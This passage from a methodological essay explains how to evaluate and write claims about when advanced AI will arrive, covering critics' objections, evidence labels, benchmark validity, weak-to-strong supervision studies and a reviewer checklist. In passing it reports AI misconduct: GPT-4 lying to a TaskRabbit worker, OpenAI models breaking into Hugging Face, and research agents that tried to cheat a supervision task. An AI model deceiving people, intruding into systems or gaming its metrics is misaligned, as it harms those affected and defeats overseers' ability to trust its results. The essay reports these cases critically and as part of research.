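With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 pieces has less than a 1% chance. The chance of success falls exponentially with length, as in the half-life rule for long tasks. Halving *e* roughly doubles the length that a model can manage at any given success rate, so the limit is not fixed. The formula also assumes that models never correct their mistakes, but reasoning models do. METR's 80% time horizons have grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-4. LeCun had said that only a major redesign could fix the problem, and his defenders could argue that reasoning models are one, but he did not specify in advance what would count as a major redesign.

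Marcus made a more testable prediction in 2022, when he proposed a bet to Elon Musk. He listed five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The prediction about proofs has come closest to failing, because OpenAI's system formalised its own Navier–Stokes result, although "arbitrary" proofs are a harder test. Marcus also says that if there is ever a moment people call the singularity, it will not come this decade, and the deadlines for both predictions have yet to pass.

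*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, gave two more specific reasons for expecting AGI to take decades. It argued that AI was succeeding only at tasks that need no context and that a qualified person could finish in minutes, without revising anything. AI now completes some tasks that take people many hours, far beyond that limit. The post also objected that nobody had explained how larger models would acquire long-term memory. This objection has held up better, since GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

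Riemer and Peter rely on the same limitation, which is that a model's internal settings are fixed once a company has trained it. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 learned nothing from doing so. Riemer and Peter conclude that AI cannot make itself smarter, though they accept that models generate training data and write code within a process that people start. But recursive self-improvement only requires AI to build a better successor, which a model with fixed settings could do.

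An ability that AI systems lack delays a milestone only if researchers take longer to develop it than to do the rest of the work. Suppose the trend reaches the threshold in 2029. The milestone still arrives in 2029 if somebody solves long-term memory in 2028, but it slips to 2045 if memory takes that long. Critics who say that something is missing therefore have to argue that it will still be missing when the trend reaches the threshold, and forecasters have to explain why it won't be.

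The blog post also gives a general reason to expect forecasts to be too early. People discover what a task involves only by working on it. Nobody knew how many strange situations a self-driving car would meet until the cars were on the road, where pranksters put traffic cones on their bonnets and one drove into wet concrete. If a capability measure gains *g* points a year but researchers also raise their estimate of the threshold by *h* points a year, then

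wait = (*T* − *M*) / (*g* − *h*)

where *T* is today's estimate of the threshold and *M* is the current score. With a gap of 30 points and a gain of 15 a year, the wait is two years if the threshold stays put, six years if it rises by 10 a year, and endless if it rises by 15.

Critics who "move the goalposts" after an AI system succeeds at a task may not be cheating, because they may have learned that the task never required real intelligence. But if they can say this after any success, their position is impossible to refute. To avoid this, a critic has to name the test beforehand, as Marcus did.

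### "If this comes" turns into "since this is coming"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described another kind of speculation in *If and Then* (2007), which is about nanotechnology and the ethics of improving human bodies and minds. He noticed that many arguments open with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if people ever conquer ageing, they will face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann had no objection to that sentence. He objected when writers dropped the "if" and treated anyone who doubted that research could soon defeat ageing as complicit in murder.

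He called this foreshortening the conditional. A timeline claim can go through the same change in three sentences:

1. If time horizons keep doubling every three months, and success in tests carries over to real projects, AI will complete research projects that last months by mid-2028.
2. AI could complete such projects by mid-2028.
3. Governments have until mid-2028 to prepare.

Suppose the trend has a 50% chance of holding and, if it does, the tests have a 40% chance of carrying over. The first sentence then supports a probability of 20%, plus whatever chance there is of reaching the milestone some other way. The third sentence makes the date sound like a deadline, although the author has added no evidence in between.

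Nordmann thought growth curves made the change especially easy. His example was a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words with brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, a minute four years later. The draft minutes suggested that, at "a similar rate of progress", they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann complained that the minutes neither defended nor questioned this extrapolation, and that people used to exponential growth in computing would take it as almost a guarantee.

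The forecast of 2020 does not even follow from the devices' earlier progress. If they had kept getting 20 times faster every four years, they would have reached 150 words a minute around the end of 2012. If they had kept gaining 9.5 bits a minute each year, they would have managed about four words a minute in 2020. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early, but the technology was closer than Nordmann's tone implied. He also doubted that such devices would ever transmit thoughts, and he may still be right, because the 2023 implants decoded attempts to speak.

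Nordmann gave three reasons to resist foreshortening. First, it relies on credulity and sleight of hand. Second, ethical concern is limited, so people who direct it at implausible futures have less for technologies that already affect them. The third, that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as fundamentally different beings, is specific to human enhancement and has little bearing on when AI will be able to write software.

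Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. By this standard, some timeline claims do better than the arguments he criticised. METR and Epoch AI have put considerable work into finding out whether capability trends are real and whether they will last, a step Nordmann accused others of skipping. But unlike the climate forecasts he had in mind, a forecast of superintelligence still assumes abilities that no system has shown.

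He did not want to ban imagined futures. Philosophers have long used improbable scenarios to learn about the present, taking them "seriously enough to generate insights" without believing them. In a later chapter on the debate, Grunwald agrees that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would class such speculation as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

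Nordmann also held that a vision deserves scrutiny, whether or not it comes true, when it is used to justify research that someone is paying for now. This applies to AI companies that raise money to build AGI. A critic can ask how they are spending that money and what they think AGI is for without settling when AGI will arrive.

### The evidence is anecdotal, unreviewed or withheld

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme (secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as a sign of real language. The researcher Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously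 prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after these findings.

Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute see four faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated interpretation. One example is a famous report that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to get past a CAPTCHA, although a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. As far as they could tell, none of the main research articles they discuss had been peer reviewed. They also warn of groupthink, because most of this research comes from a small, close-knit community whose members expect AGI soon.

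These critics want better research because they take the risks of AI seriously. They don't argue that AI is harmless or that progress is slow, and they cite the seven-month doubling time in the length of tasks AI can complete as a reason to expect more capable agents.

Only some of this criticism applies to timeline claims. METR's time horizons come from many tasks, with a fixed scoring rule and a human comparison, all of which the observers of the chimpanzee Washoe lacked. An announcement of one impressive discovery that leaves out the failed attempts is much closer to the anecdote that Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Claims that AI is speeding up research are especially hard to check against a control, because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI.

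Forecasters can fairly reply that peer review is slow. If horizons double every four months, a paper that spends a year in review describes models three doublings behind the frontier. Publishing quickly also lets outsiders find mistakes, as titotal did with *AI 2027*, but only if they can see the evidence. After Anthropic redacted METR's report in November 2026, a sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is far more worried about an intelligence explosion, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

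Withheld evidence does not make a conclusion false, but readers should be less confident in it.

### The claim serves the person who makes it

The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists three explanations for the warnings of that November. The experts could be spectacularly wrong, right, or exaggerating "in service of relevance or funding". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly argue that people can project either utopia or disaster onto AGI to support their calls for more power and resources.

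Sceptics have interests too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic making the argument, would like it to be true. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so he gains from enthusiasm about AI and may lose from fears that lead to regulation. Critics can dismiss any opinion by pointing to the interests behind it, but this doesn't help them learn when AI will reach a milestone.

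Motives matter much less when readers can check a claim than when they have to take someone's word for it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the next day. Outsiders have checked the code, and their results do not depend on why Anthropic chose that week, though the timing might make a reader suspicious. The company's interests still matter for anything outsiders cannot check, such as how much of the work Claude did.

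Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the matter either. Investors pushed it 17% above the offer price, but this is weak evidence that they ignored the warnings or thought a catastrophe unlikely. Shares would be worthless after a catastrophe whatever anyone had paid for them, so the price mostly reflects what investors expect if no catastrophe happens.

### Sceptics also owe an argument

The claim that advanced AI will not arrive soon is also a timeline claim, so it too needs a milestone, evidence and a probability. Sceptical forecasts have also often failed. *The AI Progress Paradox*, which put AGI decades away, acknowledges that in recent years people have often said confidently that AI would take a long time to do something, shortly before it did it.

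Nordmann was wary of this reply. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption". Nordmann accused him of reversing the burden of proof, so that people who refuse to prepare for an unknown future have to justify themselves. He read Bostrom as inferring equal probability from uncertainty, and compared this to creationists' demand for equal treatment on the grounds that biologists lack absolute proof.

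He was right that ignorance does not make two possibilities equally likely. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, which does not require a probability anywhere near 50%. It is fairer to ask whoever states a probability, high or low, to justify it.

A sceptic can meet this burden by citing the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, on the institute's demanding definition. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1.7% a year, or about 5% before 2030. The panel therefore supports someone who is 95% sure that AGI won't arrive before 2030, but someone who is 99.9% sure needs a reason to think the chance is about 50 times smaller. Such extreme confidence is harder to defend because the panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious.

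### What a modest probability justifies

Many people who call for preparation do not claim that advanced AI is likely to arrive soon. They argue that even a modest chance is enough, given how much is at stake. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a fraction *e* of a loss *L*, which occurs with probability *p* if nobody acts. The measure is worth taking if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of a measure that would prevent 1% of that loss, the measure pays off when *p* is above 10%, so justifying it would not require showing that AGI is coming in 2027.

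The argument is sound, but it does not justify every measure. Applying it whenever *L* is large enough would mean acting even on a one-in-a-million chance. Since people can imagine any number of disasters, this would soon use up the ethical concern that Nordmann wanted to save. The argument therefore requires evidence for a lower limit on *p*, beyond the mere possibility of the event.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are mainly about *e*. They compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could have thought usefully about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They write that if superintelligence arrives, people will then be better able to prepare for what follows. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, takes them to mean that AI safety laws passed now would aim at the wrong targets. In the example above, a measure that prevents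 only 0.05% of the loss would not be worth its cost even if the loss were certain. But if progress is as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, there may be little time to prepare after superintelligence arrives, so the advice to wait also depends on a timeline.

It also matters whether a measure has a one-off or a yearly cost. A one-off cost can be worthwhile whenever AI arrives, as long as the measure is still useful by then. A yearly cost has to be justified by the chance that the measure will be needed that year. The panel's answers imply about a 2% chance of AGI in the 14 months to the end of 2027, while Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for TED-AI, a more demanding milestone. A government that accepted the middle of their range could justify spending about 25 times as much on temporary restrictions as one that accepted the panel's estimate.

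| Action | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Make AI companies report how much of their research AI does | A modest probability, since it costs little and helps to show whether the date is near |
| Write rules that take effect at a capability milestone | A modest probability and a milestone that someone can test for |
| Fund safety research that will take ten years | A good chance that advanced AI is more than ten years away |
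| Pause frontier development for a year | A substantial chance of serious harm soon, and a plan for using the time |
| Give up a long training course or spend retirement savings | A near and firm date, since the decision is hard to reverse |

A small chance of AGI by 2030 is a reason to prepare quickly, but it leaves a large chance that AGI comes later, and some of the best preparation for that is research that takes many years. Such research is easy to overlook, but anyone who justifies urgent measures by saying AGI might come soon should also accept that it might come later.

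### Which objections defeat a claim

| Objection | Effect |
|---|---|
| The milestone is undefined | Defeats the claim, because there is no event to date |
| Adoption is slow | Defeats an inference from ability straight to social effects, and leaves a claim about ability alone |
| Current methods lack something | Weakens the claim by adding a possible delay of unknown length |
| "If" has become "since" | Concerns the claim's use, and defeats advice that needs more certainty than the forecast provides |
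| The evidence is anecdotal, unreviewed or withheld | Weakens the claim, and leaves it without support if there is no other evidence |
| The claim serves its author | Weakens whatever readers must take on trust |

The objection about definitions does not refute the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although outsiders would struggle to verify the milestone. Slow adoption barely affects the forecast, since an AI company would be the first user. The withheld evidence is a more serious problem, because much of the case for acceleration depends on it. A critic could accept the forecast completely and still reject the pause that Lifland and colleagues recommend, by disputing how much harm would follow or how much of it a pause would prevent.

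## Keeping demonstrated capabilities apart from hypothetical systems in writing

Several of the critics' objections concern how authors write, so authors can address them in advance. Readers should be able to tell whether each statement describes an existing system or a hypothetical one. Before working on the wording, an author should check whether the argument needs a date.

### Whether the paper needs a date

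An author can test whether an argument depends on a date by assuming first that the milestone is five years away, then that it is thirty years away. If nothing changes, the author can delete the date. The case for better tests of deception in current models, for example, usually holds with either date, so opening such a paper with a sentence about AGI by 2030 only gives critics something to attack. If some recommendations change, the author should say which ones depend on the date. If the whole argument fails at thirty years, the date is a premise and needs as much support as any other.

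Sarma and colleagues sort policies in a similar way. They think expertise in evaluating AI, systems for tracking its capabilities, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements assume a short timeline, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce assumes a longer one. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to be explicit about such assumptions.

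The check can also show that a measure would take too long. For example, Sarma and colleagues note that setting up extra unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work. They admit that many of their recommendations would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. An author who recommends something slow should therefore run the argument a third time, with the milestone two years away.

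### Five labels for kinds of support

If the date stays, the author can label each statement about AI by what supports it:

| Label | Example | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in use | Agents at OpenAI completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour requests on their own in October 2026 | Who chose the work, who judged success and how often the system failed |
| Observed in a test | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness | The details on the earlier reporting list for single results, and what the test measures |
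| Inferred from a trend | The 50% time horizon will reach a working month between January 2027 and February 2028 if it keeps growing | The measure, the models included, the growth rate, the last data point and a range |
| Output of a model | Software progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over AI research | The assumptions, who chose them and the result under other reasonable values |
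| Supposed for the sake of argument | A superhuman assistant writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow | The word "suppose", and a note of which conclusions need the supposition to come true |

Only statements with one of the first two labels describe demonstrated capabilities. A sentence that combines several kinds of support should get the weakest label among them. For example, "Astra's score shows that AI will soon do research" begins with a test result, but the claim about research is at best an inference from a trend.

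A cited forecast gets the same label as whatever the forecaster based it on. If the forecaster gave no reasons, the writer can report only that the forecaster believes it.

Authors should also say when readers cannot see the evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public information. A company's statement about an unreleased model may describe something its staff observed, but everyone else has only the company's report of it.

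A reviewer can label each claim in the margin as demonstrated or hypothetical, then look for places where the label changes without an "if" or "suppose" in the sentence. The reviewer should also judge the evidence separately from the conclusion. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but would probably have rejected it on the risk report's evidence alone.

### What a benchmark score measures

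An author who cites a test result also needs a reason to think the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability the author names. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. They describe a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together represent a "phenomenon", the ability people want to know about.

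Bean and colleagues give GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as one example. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the score counts exact matches. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. They are less comfortable with treating the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also test reading and arithmetic. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training.

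An author who cites a benchmark can't assume that its creators gave evidence that it measures what it claims to. Only 53% of the benchmark articles reviewed gave such evidence, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

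These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, including some that timeline claims rely on, but its eight recommendations apply to those too. They include defining the phenomenon, choosing representative tasks, checking for contamination, reporting uncertainty and studying the errors.

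The choice of test tasks matters especially for timeline claims. Bean and colleagues point out that mathematics exams written for students without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a test can rank today's models correctly and still be a poor measure of how close they are to a milestone, if the milestone involves work the test leaves out.

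### Verbs and tenses that blur the labels

"Can" may mean that a system did something once, that it usually does it, or that nothing in principle prevents it. "AI can do an afternoon of a researcher's work" would overstate the ability of agents that usually fail at such work. The past tense with a success rate, as in "agents completed 35% of the requests", avoids the problem.

Describing a hypothetical system with "will" makes it sound sure to be built. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study of how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) write that future superhuman models "will behave in complex ways too difficult for humans to reliably evaluate". That is a claim both that such models are coming and that they will behave this way. Changing "will" to "would" leaves only the second claim, which is all the study needs.

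Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) open *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by saying that language models are "rapidly approaching, and in some domains surpassing, human-level capabilities". "Approaching" implies an endpoint, a distance from it and a speed, but they don't say which capabilities or which humans they mean, or how fast the models are approaching them. Their theorems and experiments don't depend on this claim.

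Writing "once" instead of "if" can make a hypothetical system sound inevitable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks what people will do "once models become smarter than us", but later refers more carefully to models "we might one day need to oversee".

In their conclusion, Burns and colleagues describe superhuman models this decade as "increasingly plausible." Readers can infer that estimates have risen, but not how high they are, because the phrase would be true whether researchers had raised them from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 60%.

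### An introductory paragraph, rewritten

This invented paragraph resembles many introductions:

> GPT-6 Astra has achieved human-level reasoning, scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. AI can already do days of expert work, and its capabilities double every four months. It is rapidly approaching the point where it will take over AI research. Experts agree that AGI is only a few years away. Superintelligence will follow within the decade, so governments must act now.

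Nearly every phrase claims more than the evidence behind it:

| Wording | Where it slides |
|---|---|
| "has achieved human-level reasoning" | From a score on puzzle games to a general ability |
| "99.9%" | From a result with one harness to a result for the model |
| "can already do days of expert work" | From succeeding half the time on software tests to doing expert work in general |
| "its capabilities double" | From the length of tasks to capability itself |
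| "is rapidly approaching the point where it will" | From a trend to an event, with no condition and no threshold |
| "Experts agree" | From some forecasts to a consensus |
| "will follow within the decade" | From AGI to superintelligence, with no evidence about the time between them |
| "so governments must act now" | From a date to an unnamed action |

A version that keeps the same order might read:

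> In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with ARC Prize's Standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for it. Earlier in the year, METR put the 50% time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on software tasks, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons keep doubling every three to seven months, they will reach a working month between January 2027 and February 2028. Agents do worse on real work. In October, those at OpenAI completed only 35% of researchers' four-to-eight-hour requests on their own. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, while the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. We do not estimate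 when, or whether, superintelligence would follow. We recommend that governments require AI companies to report how much of their research AI performs, which would be useful on any of these timelines.

Critics of this version might still say that software tasks are the wrong measure, or that the panel has been too cautious in the past, but they would be able to see which claim they were disputing.

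The new paragraph is about three times as long as the old one, and few papers can spare that much space. Since the paper's recommendation doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives, the author could cut almost all of the paragraph and write: "Forecasts of AI that could automate AI research or most desk work run from 2027 to beyond 2050, and our proposal would be useful across that range."

### Experiments that use today's models as stand-ins

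Nobody can experiment on a superhuman model, so safety researchers often use current models to represent future ones. Burns and colleagues, for example, used a small model to represent the human supervisors and a large one to represent the superhuman AI.

They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

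share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 70% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for trusting its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the share was usually around 10%. Developers use such predictions to train models to behave as people want, so this task is the closest of the three to the problem that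 motivated the study.

The study demonstrates that, in 2023, large models usually did better than the smaller models that supervised them. Applying this to future systems requires another premise, that superhuman models will respond to human labels much as GPT-4 responded to labels from a far weaker model. Burns and colleagues give two main reasons to doubt it:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no special training in imitating small ones, which may have made the small models' mistakes harder to copy.
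- The large models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks. No such text may exist for superhuman abilities, so those abilities could be harder to draw out.

Both differences make the experiment easier than the real problem, so its failures are more likely to carry over than its successes. If plain training recovers only 10% of the gap in the experiment, there is little reason to expect it to do well on the real problem. Recovering 80% would be much weaker evidence of success on the real problem than recovering 10% would be of failure. This reasoning would fail if some other difference made the real problem easier. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models.

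The experiment provides no evidence about when such models will be built, and the question of how to supervise them would be the same whether they were five years away or thirty.

Yao and colleagues later tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models, and found that the effect appeared only after enough pretraining. This is consistent with the worry that models had already picked up the answers from human text, but also with the more hopeful explanation that pretraining gives models a general understanding that flawed labels can bring out. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training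 the strong model for too long on weak labels.

The gap between students trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels has not closed in general. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes it as persistent and adds that confidently wrong labels can make a student's training fail completely when the data change, as they would if people used a method on problems harder than any they could check.

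The most impressive later result comes from an Anthropic study in April 2026. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding results worse.

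The researchers found no significant improvement when they tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as one that had recovered 78%, so the method that recovered 97% may never have been tested at that scale.

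The two accounts also differ in emphasis. Wen and colleagues write in their summary that the agents "outperform human researchers" and conclude that AI can already automate research on problems with a measurable outcome. Anthropic warns that the result does not make current models general-purpose alignment researchers, because the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score. Some agents even tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one ignored the supervisor and told the large model to choose the most common answer.

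An author who cites the 97% as evidence that AI will solve alignment must also assume that small models are representative of superhuman ones, and that a problem with an automatic score is representative of the rest of alignment research.

Researchers can test such premises by making the stand-in more realistic. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this for two related approaches: training models on easy problems in the hope that they improve on hard ones, and training them without outside labels. They thought earlier tests were too convenient, so they added complications that real tasks might have. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a particular answer, which could distract the model from whether the answer was right. In another, nearly all the training examples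 were harmless, as they might be for someone looking for rare malicious code. In a third, some questions had no correct answer.

Every existing method tested did significantly worse on the new data, and combining methods helped only partly. Results from a convenient stand-in can therefore overstate how well a method works. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact scores.

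An author can make the extra premise visible by stating it in a separate sentence: "GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. If superhuman models respond similarly to human labels, human supervision would draw out some of their abilities but leave many unused."

### Saying in advance what would move the date

Forecasters who decide what a result means only after seeing it can fit almost any result to the date they had already predicted. They can avoid this by naming in advance a measure, a deadline, and the results that would make them move that date earlier or later.

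Suppose an author wants to forecast when agents at OpenAI will complete month-long research requests 80% of the time. On the rough success curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's figures, this would happen in the second half of 2030 if horizons on real work double every five months, and around 2041 if they double every 19 months. If the curve keeps its shape, the share of four-to-eight-hour requests that agents complete on their own would rise from 35% in October 2026 to about 61% a year later at the faster rate, or about 42% at the slower one. The author could write:

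> I expect this milestone in 2030. If agents complete 60% to 70% of four-to-eight-hour requests in October 2027, I will keep that date. If they complete more than 70%, I will move it earlier, and if they complete 42% or less, I will move it to around 2041. If OpenAI changes how it counts requests, I will treat the result as uninformative.

A benchmark used to support a timeline claim should leave room for scores to improve. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, after which a high score no longer justifies an earlier forecast for advanced AI.

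The planned changes to a forecast also have to balance. If an author gives a milestone a 50% chance, and expects with 40% probability a good result that would raise this to 65%, then a bad result must lower it to 40%, because 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. An author who can name results that would bring the date closer, but none that would push it back, should already have chosen an earlier date or is not treating the evidence evenly.

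Committing to change a forecast is easier than committing to change a policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessing plans but are wary of "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people tend to argue about its significance when AI crosses it.

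### Whether hedging hides urgent warnings

Some people who expect advanced AI soon will object that writing this carefully is dangerous, because a minister who reads one page may remember only that experts disagree, and careful writers may lose the argument to confident ones. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a year of balanced writing could leave governments with a year less to prepare.

The objection is right about vague hedges. Piling up qualifiers, as in "It may be possible that some trends could suggest," neither helps readers nor makes a claim more accurate. But a warning can be both clear and conditional: "AI could take over AI research as early as 2027, and governments should prepare for that now." One hedge is enough, and the supporting evidence can follow in the next paragraph. If space is short, the condition to keep is the one that would change the reader's decision.

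Leaving out the uncertainty also causes harm. Sarma and colleagues observe that the harm from preparing too little would be vivid, while the harm from preparing too much is spread out and easy to overlook. For example, badly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that was never done.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up development. A confident announcement that superintelligence is coming by 2030 could therefore encourage the race its author wants to slow. The same announcement might instead persuade governments to regulate, and nobody can be sure which effect would be larger. Authors who sound certain also risk losing their readers' trust if the date passes and superintelligence hasn't arrived, and those readers may ignore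 a later, correct warning.

### Checklist

An author can work through these questions in order before submitting a paper, and a reviewer can use the same list.

**The date**

1. What changes if the milestone is five years away, or thirty? If nothing does, delete the date.
2. Could anyone check whether AI has reached the milestone?
3. Does the date mean "possible by", "more likely than not by" or "if the trend holds, by"?

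**The evidence**

4. Which of the five labels does each statement about AI carry, and has the author supplied what must accompany it?
5. What does each benchmark measure, and does the text claim any broader ability?
6. Does every trend come with its measure, period, growth rate and range?
7. If current models stand in for future ones, which premise connects them, and do the known differences make the experiment easier or harder than the real case?
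8. Which evidence can readers not see?

**The wording**

9. Do "can", "will", "once" or "is approaching" hide a success rate or a condition?
10. Does every "if" in the body survive in the abstract, title and conclusion?

**The use**

11. Which results would move the date earlier or later, and by how much?
12. Has the author cited at least one credible forecast that disagrees?
13. Which recommendations depend on the date, and how likely must it be to justify them?
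14. For the reviewer: would the conclusion still be convincing on the evidence in the paper alone?
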